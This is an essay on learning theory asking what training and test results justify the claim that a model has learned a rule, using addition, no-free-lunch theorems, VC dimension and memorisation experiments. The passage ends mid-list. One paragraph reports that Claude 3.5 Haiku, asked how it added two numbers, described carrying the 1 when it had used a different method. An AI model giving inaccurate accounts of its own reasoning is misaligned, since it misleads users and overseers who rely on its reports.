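# What Limits on Generalisation Imply for Claims About What a Trained Model Has Learned

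## What it means to say a model has learned a rule and not just its examples

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer program has fitted to examples. An engineer supplies inputs with the right answers, a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers mostly match, and people then use the model on new inputs. When it does well on those too, they often say that it has learned a rule, or picked up the structure of the task, and has not merely memorised its data. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a model fitted to examples can do well on new inputs. Some of its best-known results are lower bounds, which prove that every method of a given kind makes at least a certain amount of error, or needs at least a certain amount of data or testing. If these bounds hold, some common arguments that a model has learned something are not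 valid as they stand.

### Adding two numbers

Addition is a good running example because everybody knows the right answers and the cases are easy to count. There are a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 of these pairs, or 1%, with their correct answers.

In learning theory, the distribution is the chance process that produces inputs; here, every pair is equally likely. The training sample is the 10,000 pairs, which the standard theory treats as independent draws from the distribution. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions the training procedure could return. For a neural network, that means every function the network can compute under some setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

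Training error is the share of the training sample that the model gets wrong. Population error is the model's expected error on fresh inputs from the same distribution, and the generalisation gap is population error minus training error. People usually can't compute population error, because that would take every possible input, so they estimate it on held-out examples that played no part in training or choosing the model.

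Training might produce a lookup table, the carrying rule taught in school, or a faulty rule. The lookup table stores the 10,000 training pairs and has no answer for anything else. The faulty rule in this example carries correctly except on the 100 pairs of numbers ending in 5 that total 1,000 (5 + 995, 15 + 985, and so on up to 995 + 5). On each of these, it loses the carry into the hundreds column and answers 900.

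| | Training error | Population error | Chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | about 99% | practically nil |
| Carrying rule | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Faulty rule | 0 or close to it | 0.01% | about 90% |

The table scores about 1% on random pairs because a random pair has about a 1% chance of being in it. Its generalisation gap is therefore about 99 percentage points. A random pair has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding the 100 pairs that the faulty rule gets wrong, so the chance that 1,000 random pairs all avoid them is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905. For the 10,000 pairs in the training sample, the chance is about 0.37, so the sample could easily contain no evidence against the faulty rule.

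This fault is contrived, but faults of its kind are realistic. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) splits column addition into subtasks, one of which deals only with consecutive carries. When the digits in a column total 9, a carry that arrives from the right has to pass through to the left. A model could handle ordinary carries and still get this wrong. A carry that starts in the units column runs through both of the other columns in 4,500 of the million pairs. A rule that failed on all 4,500 would give at least one wrong answer in 1,000 random tests about 99% of the time. A rule that failed on only 100 of them would usually pass all 1,000 tests. With five-digit numbers there are 10 billion possible questions, which leaves far more room for rare faults.

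The capacity of a hypothesis class is how many different labellings of a dataset it can fit. For yes/no questions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if every possible assignment of yes and no to those points is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

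One simple class contains the functions that return yes for every number below some cut-off and no for the rest. It shatters the single point 5, because a cut-off of 6 gives yes and a cut-off of 4 gives no. It can't shatter 5 and 8 together, because any cut-off above 8 is also above 5, so no cut-off gives no for 5 and yes for 8. The same is true of any other two points, so the VC dimension is 1. A much larger class contains every possible table of yes/no answers to whether each of the million pairs has a sum of at least 1,000. That class can fit any set of answers, right or wrong, so its VC dimension is a million.

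The VC dimension is a property of the class of functions a learner can return, not of the function that training returns. That very large class also contains the table of correct answers, and a high-capacity learner may well return it.

### Three claims in one sentence

"It has learned addition" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Saying that a model has learned a rule can mean that its population error, the average error over the training distribution, is low. The carrying rule meets this standard, and so does the faulty rule, which is 99.99% accurate.

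Saying that a model has learned a rule can also be a claim about coverage, meaning that the model is right across a whole task family, which is every case the claimed capability includes, tested or not. The faulty rule doesn't have this coverage. The family may also include inputs that the training distribution could never produce, since most people who say that a model can add don't mean only numbers up to 999. Correct behaviour on inputs outside the training distribution is extrapolation, and a low population error doesn't guarantee it.

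Saying that a model has learned to add can also be a claim about mechanism, that something inside the model computes sums in the way the speaker has in mind, such as column by column with carries. Coverage doesn't require this, since a table with all million answers would be right on every pair from 0 to 999 without adding anything. A model with a sound mechanism can also still give wrong answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her, and a language model may fail a test because of the prompt's format.

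Studies of real networks suggest that a model can give accurate answers without having learned a general algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and three other models do arithmetic on small numbers. They found a sparse set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a subtraction whose result falls between 150 and 180, and slightly raise the scores of matching answers. Together, these small increases give the right answer the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

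Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. The model gets the correct answer, 95, but when a user asks how, it describes carrying the 1, which is not the method it used.

Other results look closer to the school method. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that a language model's internal states while adding several numbers separate according to the incoming carry. But the task alone doesn't seem to determine which method a model learns. Experiments in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) showed that when each number is a single token (one unit of text), several strategies for addition are available, and the resulting representation depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

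### The usual argument

People usually get from a test score to a claim about learning in four steps:

1. The model is right on inputs that were not in its training data.
2. A system that had only memorised its data would not be.
3. So the model has extracted some structure from the data.
4. That structure is the one we name, so it will hold in cases that nobody has tested.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the language model GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers tested it on 2,000 random sums of numbers from 0 to 999, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It got 80.2% right. They searched the training data for the same problems in two written forms and found only 17 of them (0.8%). They also noticed that the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, and concluded that the model was attempting the computation "rather than memorizing a table".

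Seventeen stored answers can't account for about 1,600 correct ones unless the search missed a great many, which is a good argument that GPT-3 wasn't relying on a memorised table of whole sums. But the same model got only 25–26% right with four-digit numbers and 9–10% with five-digit ones. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign of at least some capacity to generalise to longer numbers. It is also a sign that GPT-3 hadn't learned addition as a rule that covered numbers of any length, whatever structure it had extracted.

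The value of the first step depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. In an experiment very close to the running example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*) trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. They deliberately over-represented short numbers in this sample and balanced the number of carries. On random sums, the model scored 87.18% when it wrote answers in the normal order and 99.97% when it wrote them units first, so that each digit depended only on two input digits and a carry.

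Lee and colleagues then left 500 numbers out of training, and the units-first model still scored 100% on the excluded set, which it could not have done with a table of memorised pairs. When they instead removed the digit 5 from the units position, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. Models also struggled with digit lengths missing from their training data. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models learn a mapping confined to the digit lengths they trained on, which is more than memorisation but less than an understanding of arithmetic. That seems right, because the evidence quite strongly supports the claim that the models learned some structure but hardly supports the claim that they learned addition.

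Whether a memoriser fails on new inputs depends on what it stores. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) used a baseline that stores only single-column facts from the training data. Each fact gives the output digit and outgoing carry for two digits and an incoming carry, and there are only 200 such facts. When Shintani withheld a random fifth of all two-digit sums from training, the baseline scored 100% on them, but it scored 0% on a split designed to test long chains of carries.

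It is fair to reply that storing 200 column facts and chaining them together is the carrying rule. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, distinguishes memorising from having a rule by compression, because a pure memoriser's description grows with the amount of data and a rule's doesn't. The table of pairs doubles when the training sample doubles, but the table of column facts never exceeds 200 entries. On this view, memorising and having a rule are two ends of a scale, and most real systems are in between.

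Most of the difficulty is in going from the claim that a model has learned some structure to the claim that it has learned the one we name, such as addition. Shintani trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on all 10,000 two-digit sums, and it got 92% of them exactly right. It got 0.08% right when the same sums were written in a three-digit layout (049+007 instead of 49+07).

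Adding the new layout to the training data helped, but it exposed a subtler problem. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 when the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. Every training example therefore fits both a rule that treats the hundreds digit as a place value and a rule that treats it as a carry marker. On three-digit sums, the model's behaviour fitted the carry-marker rule.

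Freeborn recounts an even simpler case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. The intended rule seems obvious to people, but many other functions also fit the examples, and people prefer this one. Whatever gives a learner such a preference is its inductive bias, and a network's bias need not match ours.

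Researchers who study benchmarks have a similar worry. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats capabilities as theoretical properties that an evaluator infers from scores, and holds that this inference needs its own argument for validity. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes asking whether a benchmark can distinguish the claimed capability from other ways of getting the same score. A random held-out test of three-digit addition mostly can't distinguish the carrying rule from the faulty one.

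### How to read an impossibility theorem

Impossibility theorems bear directly on this argument, but it is easy to read too much into them. Many negative results about learning have the form "for every learner, there is some distribution on which it does badly". This is much weaker than the claim that there is a single distribution on which every learner does badly. The bad distribution can be different for each learner, and another learner may do perfectly well on it.

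Suppose a learner has seen the correct sum for every pair of numbers except 475 and 525. Whatever it answers for that pair, some function matches all the sums it has seen but gives a different answer there. So every learner fails on some function. But if the function is addition, a learner that adds will answer correctly, and the argument doesn't show that addition is hard to learn.

The existence of some hard case does not show that a particular case is hard. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a loose version of the classical result about VC dimension, that models able to memorise their training data can have arbitrarily bad test error. The result allows for high test error but doesn't predict it, so it is consistent with the network that Lee and colleagues trained, which reached 99.97% even though it had more than a thousand parameters for every training example. Applying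 the worst case to an actual model requires a further argument that the model's task resembles the hard one.

Dismissing a theorem because its worst case hasn't occurred is just as mistaken. If every learner fails on some distribution, we can't validly infer that a learner has low population error from the fact that it fitted its data without a further premise about the learner or the distribution. That premise may be true, and in the case of addition it may even be obvious, but someone has to state it, and the debate is then about the evidence for it.

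Other theorems apply to every estimator, meaning every procedure that turns test results into a verdict. The faulty rule gives a small example. Suppose we use any procedure to decide, from the answers to 1,000 random pairs, whether the carrying rule or the faulty rule produced them. With probability of about 0.905, none of the 100 bad pairs comes up. Both rules then give identical answers, so the procedure has to treat them alike, and its verdict is wrong for one of them. The chance of mistaking the carrying rule for the faulty rule and the chance of the opposite mistake therefore add up to at least 0.905, so at least one of them is above 45%.

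No statistical method can get around this if it relies on answers to 1,000 random pairs, because the proof covers every such procedure. It doesn't cover testers who choose their own questions. A tester who suspects that long carries cause trouble can type in 475 + 525 and needs only that one question. Replies to impossibility theorems usually start from conditions like this one.

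## Why no learner works without assumptions: the no-free-lunch theorems

A learner that has seen every sum except 475 + 525 still has to guess that one, and for any guess, some function fits all the sums it has seen but gives a different answer here. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this to whole sets of unseen inputs. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the best-known versions in the 1990s. They considered every function that could have produced the labels, weighted them equally, and proved that every learning algorithm has the same average error on inputs outside its training data. For yes/no questions that average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

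### Eight bowls of oatmeal

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. A learner sees the correct label for six kinds and has to predict the other two.

Suppose that none of the six was tasty. There are four possibilities for the remaining two, and the learner has to pick one of them:

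| True labels of the two unseen bowls | Error if the learner predicts "neither is tasty" | Error if it predicts "only the second is tasty" | Error if it predicts "both are tasty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tasty | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Only the second tasty | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Only the first tasty | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Both tasty | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fourth possible prediction, that only the first is tasty, also averages 50%. This holds however the learner arrived at its prediction and whatever the six known labels were. Six bowls can be labelled in 64 ways, and each labelling can be completed in four ways, which gives 256 possible functions. The average is 50% within every group of four, so it is 50% overall.

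The same reasoning works for any number of inputs, because exactly half of the functions that fit the data give "yes" on any particular unseen input. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for more than two labels. With k labels the average error is (k − 1)/k, so a learner choosing among ten labels is wrong 90% of the time on average.

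These averages cover only unseen inputs, whereas population error also counts inputs seen in training. If all eight kinds of bowl are equally common and the learner has memorised six of them, its population error averages 2/8 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Wolpert thinks error on unseen inputs is the more natural measure of generalisation, but most of learning theory uses population error.

### A bad case for every learner

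Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook gives a different version of the theorem that doesn't assume all functions are equally likely. For any learner that answers yes/no questions, and any sample size up to half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which the learner's expected population error is at least 1/4 but another learner's error is zero.

The proof averages over labellings only to show that a bad one exists. Suppose there are 2n inputs, all equally likely, and n training examples. The examples cover at most half of the inputs. Averaged over all labellings, the learner's error on the rest is 50%, so its average population error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling must be as bad as the average. On that labelling the learner has an expected error of 1/4 or more, while a learner that always returns that labelling, whatever its training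 data, makes no mistakes.

A learner with an expected error of 1/4 must also fail fairly often, getting at least an eighth of the inputs wrong on at least one training sample in seven. If p is the chance that the error is 1/8 or more, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proved results that also do not rely on an average. They concern learners that predict each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits before it. In the simplest case, a learner succeeds on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Every learner succeeds on only countably many sequences (no more than there are whole numbers) and fails on uncountably many, a larger infinity. The digits up to the learner's last mistake determine the rest of the sequence, because every later digit matches the learner's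 prediction, and there are only countably many finite beginnings.

Belot shows that, for some of these problems, every learner has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in other cases too. Some learners are therefore better than others, though none is best, whereas Wolpert claims that all learners are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the right conclusion is weaker than Wolpert's: no learner that takes only data as input does well in every situation where some other such learner does well.

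### The sceptical argument

It is tempting to go further and conclude that nobody can justifiably say that a model has learned anything. The argument might go like this:

1. Averaged over all the functions that fit the training data, every learner does no better than guessing on unseen inputs.
2. The training data give us no reason to think that any of these functions is more likely than the others.
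3. So we have no reason to expect a trained model to beat guessing on unseen inputs.
4. To say that the model has learned a rule is to say, at the very least, that it will beat guessing on them.
5. So nobody is justified in saying that a model has learned a rule.

The first premise is a theorem, and the fourth seems fair for claims about accuracy or coverage. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

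Lattimore and Hutter object that giving every function equal weight already assumes that training data are no evidence about unseen cases. This is a very strong assumption, even though equal weighting looks like a modest way to express ignorance. Suppose that people have seen a blue sky for 1,000 years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally likely, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, and another million years of blue skies wouldn't change that.

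In the 1990s Wolpert replied that the user of an algorithm must show that the true weighting favours it. He also averaged over all possible weightings and found that each algorithm wins under as many of them as it loses under. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this raises the same problem again, because Wolpert would have to justify treating all weightings equally, and they think he hasn't. They also doubt that it means much to assign objective probabilities to entire learning situations.

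This seems right to me as a matter of logic, so to speak, but it leaves the sceptic with a fallback.

If we reject the uniform weighting, we still have to choose another, and Lattimore and Hutter point out that some non-uniform weightings also give every learner the same average error. Following David Hume, the sceptic can then object that we favour regular functions because the world has been regular so far, and that this kind of inference is what needs defending.

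Sterkenburg and Grünwald take their answer from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha. Every inference from data needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Someone predicting how oatmeal will taste might assume that only temperature affects the taste, which is an assumption about oatmeal rather than about nature in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this doesn't completely defeat the sceptic. Each local assumption needs support from further assumptions, which leads to a regress instead of a circular argument, but people can at least investigate local assumptions.

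On their view, many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model class the user chooses, so we can ask whether an algorithm does well relative to that class. Suppose the class contains only cut-off rules, which give yes below some number and no above it. With enough data, choosing the cut-off with the fewest training errors will get close to the best one available, while choosing the one with the most errors has no such guarantee. This justifies the first method over the second without any claim about the world as a whole, although if no cut-off fits the world well, even the best one will be poor.

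This guarantee answers the claim that all algorithms are equally unjustified. It is less help in showing that a particular model has learned a rule, because it is conditional on the hypothesis class, and we still need a reason to think that the class contains something close to the truth.

### What Wolpert takes the theorems to mean

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats a uniform weighting as a tool for proving things about other weightings, and denies that the theorems recommend it. In his view, the more basic result is that a learner's performance depends on how well its predictions align with the functions that the world tends to produce.

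In the oatmeal example, suppose that, given the six bad bowls, there is a 70% chance that neither of the other two is tasty and a 10% chance of each of the three remaining possibilities. A learner that predicts "neither" has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0, or 80%. A learner that predicts "both" gets 20%. If we swap the probabilities of "neither" and "both", the scores swap too, even though the learners are the same.

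Wolpert gives the example of cross-validation, in which a researcher repeatedly holds back part of the data, trains several algorithms on the rest, and chooses the one with the fewest errors on the held-back parts. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one with the most errors. Over all possible functions, each method beats the other equally often. Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and he notes that it is difficult even to construct functions on which it wins. He also notes that scientists argue about almost every other assumption in machine learning but not about the one that makes cross-validation work. He complains that nobody has managed to write that assumption down.

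Held-out tests are still useful despite these theorems. If a tester draws random inputs from the same distribution as future inputs, a fixed model's test error will probably be close to its population error, whatever the true function is. But Wolpert cautions that such guarantees hold the true function fixed and average over the possible data sets. Someone with a trained model knows the data but not the function, so using the guarantee to draw a conclusion about unseen inputs, given these particular data, requires an assumption about which functions are likely.

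Suppose a model answers 20 new yes/no questions correctly. Under the uniform weighting, which treats every possible set of correct answers as equally likely, this was a one-in-a-million fluke and the model has an even chance on the next question. Most people would instead conclude that the uniform weighting is wrong.

### Occam's razor as a prior

A prior is a set of weights that someone assigns to the possible functions before seeing the data. Lattimore and Hutter propose one based on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A string of a million 1s has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses usually needs a program about a million bits long. Their prior roughly halves a function's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program.

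Under this prior there is a free lunch. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm has an expected error below 50% on the unseen inputs when their number is fixed and the total number of inputs is large enough. The function that gives 1 everywhere has such a short program that its weight never falls below a fixed level, however many inputs there are. As the number of inputs grows, the weights of the functions that give 1 on every seen input and then change shrink towards zero. So a learner that has seen only 1s does better than guessing if it predicts another 1. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only some improvement on guessing.

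They also give an example in which a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its data fails badly. There are 16 four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, and each is labelled with its first digit. If the learner trains on the first eight, every label it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If a coin toss decides whether each string is included in the training data, the learner will very likely find the right rule. A preference for simplicity therefore isn't enough to justify extrapolation, even when the true rule is very simple.

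Wolpert replies that work of this kind assumes a particular prior and then shows that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with his theorems. He is right, so we need evidence rather than mathematics to determine whether real problems have simple answers and whether real learners prefer them.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to measure both in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Their test of real problems relies on the fact that random labels almost never compress. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than the string is at most 2^(1−k), so the chance of saving even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000.

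Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets. A network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a label with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to record. With ten equally likely labels, each one takes about 3.3 bits. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, recording that label takes only 0.15 bits. They added the size of the compressed network and of the decompression code, so that storing the answers in the network wouldn't count as compression. The total was still far smaller than a direct list of the labels for most of the tables of data they tried, and for two standard collections of small photographs. This rules out uniformly random labels with extremely high confidence.

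People tend to collect and publish datasets whose labels they expect to be predictable. Published datasets are therefore not a random sample of all problems, but they are a reasonable sample of the problems people train models on, which are the ones that matter for most claims about learning.

For the learners, Goldblum and colleagues ran several experiments:

- They turned rows of tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per feature, and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks did well despite the lack of any spatial structure, and a guarantee based on their short descriptions accounted for most of this.
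- They generated number sequences from small formulas and checked how probable GPT-3 found them. One such formula, (2 + i) × i, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.
- They had GPT-2 networks with random parameters, which had never seen any data, produce sequences of ten binary digits. Repetitive sequences were exponentially more common than complex ones.

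Training can't explain the result of the last experiment, so some of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture. This is a narrow kind of simplicity, though, because the experiment measured complexity by the length of the block that a sequence repeats.

Together, these results are good evidence against the sceptic's second premise, but they don't show that a network will find the rule we have in mind. A carrying rule with one rare fault is only slightly more complicated than the correct rule, so a general bias towards simplicity gives fairly weak grounds for ruling it out. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers do a bounded amount of computation per input, which prevents them from implementing many simple algorithms that would generalise well. A transformer may therefore be unable to implement a rule that is simple to program, and will have to learn something else.

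They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to choose inductive biases. This goes a little too far. They mainly argue that the theorems are a bad reason to think every problem needs its own specialised learner, and they are right. But the theorems also explain why measurements like theirs are necessary.

### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, used a worst-case result to reach a much more ambitious conclusion. They claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that nobody could do it in practice. They infer that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

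In the proof, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw perfect examples of situations and human behaviour from a distribution D. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She needs to find a program, below some size limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, and her method only has to succeed with some non-negligible probability.

The proof then uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gets examples from a distribution of yes/no questions and is promised that either a small, efficient program answers every question correctly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about computation that most experts believe but nobody had proved.

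Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, we would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so they conclude that Dr. Ingenia has no fast method.

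*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found the gap in this argument. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof runs it on an arbitrary distribution that a computer can efficiently draw examples from. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof doesn't reach a contradiction. The paper containing the proof uses the letter D for both distributions, which makes the switch easy to miss.

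Guerzhoy shows that if the argument worked, it would also prove that some plainly tractable tasks are intractable. The proof uses no facts about people, so we could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even with the task of telling dark images from bright ones by their average intensity.

The underlying mistake is to infer that a particular distribution is too hard to learn because some distributions are. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, the logic problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. The problem is intractable in general, but formulas whose clauses each contain at most two terms are easy, so nobody can call a particular formula hard without looking at its structure. Human behaviour has plenty of structure. For example, records of human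 chess moves have to reflect the rules of chess.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low bar. These concessions make her task easier, but requiring her method to work on every distribution makes it harder, perhaps enormously, and the proof gives no way to compare the two effects. The low bar is also awkward for their conclusion, because language models already predict human text far better than chance. No single system could refute the conclusion, though, since intractability concerns how the required computation grows with the size of the problem.

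The most promising repair might be to argue that human behaviour includes some of the hard distributions. People can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, and some algorithms, such as cryptographic hash functions, produce outputs that no efficient learner can predict from examples alone. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps could be part of the training data and make learning easier. And if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, the failure to learn isn't very interesting.

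In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) explains that van Rooij and colleagues proved that the systems they consider can't learn some efficiently sampled functions. This is a respectable worst-case theorem, but it is compatible with human behaviour being easy to learn, hard to learn or anything in between. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, only that this proof doesn't settle the matter.

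### Stating the assumption

The sceptical argument and the Ingenia theorem both fail because they treat the world as if it could be any function. But it is still true that every learner fails in some situations where another learner would succeed. Anyone who says that a model has learned a rule is therefore assuming that the model isn't in one of those situations. The data alone can't justify this assumption, because they are also consistent with situations in which the learner fails.

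Different claims require different assumptions. If we say that Lee and colleagues' small network will do equally well on more random sums, we assume that the new sums come from the same distribution. Saying that it can also handle a digit that never appeared in the units position during training requires the assumption that it treats that digit like the others there. Their experiment showed this second assumption to be false.

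## Why success on the training data is not evidence of learning

The lookup table, the carrying rule and the faulty rule from the addition example all fit their training sample perfectly or almost perfectly, so training error can't show which of them a model has learned. According to classical learning theory, success on the training data is evidence of learning if the hypothesis class is small compared with the training sample, because any function in the class that fits the sample will then probably have a low population error too. But experiments with random labels show that large neural networks don't meet this condition.

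### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten categories. With random labels, a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture helps to predict that label. They trained standard image networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

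| Network and dataset | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network with one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
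| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels reached high training accuracy, but their test accuracy was what guessing would give, about 10% for ten categories and 0.1% for a thousand. They had therefore only memorised the labels of their training examples. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on real labels. The networks also fitted random labels when random noise replaced the photographs.

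When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, the networks still fitted every training label, but test error rose steadily towards 90%. So a single network can pick up whatever pattern remains in the labels and memorise the rest.

The networks in the table were trained without regularisation, that is, without techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise. With two common kinds of regularisation switched on, Inception V3 still memorised 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. AlexNet was an exception, failing to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when one of these techniques, weight decay, was on. On real labels, regularisation raised ImageNet test accuracy from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the networks generalised fairly well without it.

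Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof uses d weights to place the inputs at different points along a line. It then adds n hidden units, each of which outputs zero up to a point just before one of the inputs and rises steadily after it. The first unit's slope is set to give the chosen label at the first input, the second unit's slope is set to correct the value at the second input without affecting the first, and so on. For 10,000 inputs of two numbers each, 20,002 weights are enough to fit any labels, right or wrong.

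### True guarantees that are no use

Most classical guarantees rely on uniform convergence. If someone chooses a function before drawing the training sample, its error on a large sample will probably be close to its population error. But a learner chooses its function after seeing the sample, and may choose one that happens to do unusually well on it. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability, every function in the learner's class has a training error within some margin of its population error, so the margin holds for whichever function the learner picks.

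The possible gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new examples depends on the size of the class of functions the model can learn. For N functions and n examples, a standard calculation bounds the gap at √((ln N + ln 40)/2n) with 95% confidence. With a million functions and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 3 percentage points, a useful guarantee. If the class instead contains every possible yes/no table for the million pairs of numbers, N is 2 to the power of a million and the bound is about 590 percentage points. The gap can never exceed 100 points, so this bound guarantees nothing.

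VC dimension and Rademacher complexity both extend this idea to infinite classes. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit random labels. To compute it, we give the training inputs random yes/no labels, find the function in the class that matches them best, and score the match on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. We then average this score over many random labellings. This is very close to the random-label experiment, and Zhang and colleagues infer that many networks would score about 1, which makes the resulting guarantee trivial.

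These results are consistent with the theorems, which show that low capacity implies a small generalisation gap, because these networks don't have low capacity. Training the small Inception network on random labels produced a function with a gap of about 90 percentage points, so any guarantee that covers every function the network can compute has to allow for a gap that large.

The experiment also shows that we can't infer low population error from architecture, number of examples, training settings and training accuracy alone. These were the same in both runs of the small Inception network, which reached 100% training accuracy each time, but its population error was about 14% in one run and 90% in the other. Any upper bound on population error calculated only from those facts must be the same for both runs, so it must be at least 90% to hold for the second. Zhang and colleagues make a similar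 objection to uniform stability, a property of learning algorithms that limits how much replacing one training example can change the result. Uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why supposing that training reaches only a small part of the class doesn't by itself resolve the puzzle. If the functions that training could reach formed a simple class, the gap between error on the training data and error on new examples would be small even for random labels. Errors on new examples are unavoidable when labels are random, so the networks would have made errors on the training data too. Instead, they fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

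### How training differs on real labels

The fact that a network can memorise doesn't show that it does so whenever it trains. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on noise, and found several differences:

- They trained a network once through the data from 100 different random starting points. With real images and labels, it consistently got some examples right and others wrong. With random images, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce.
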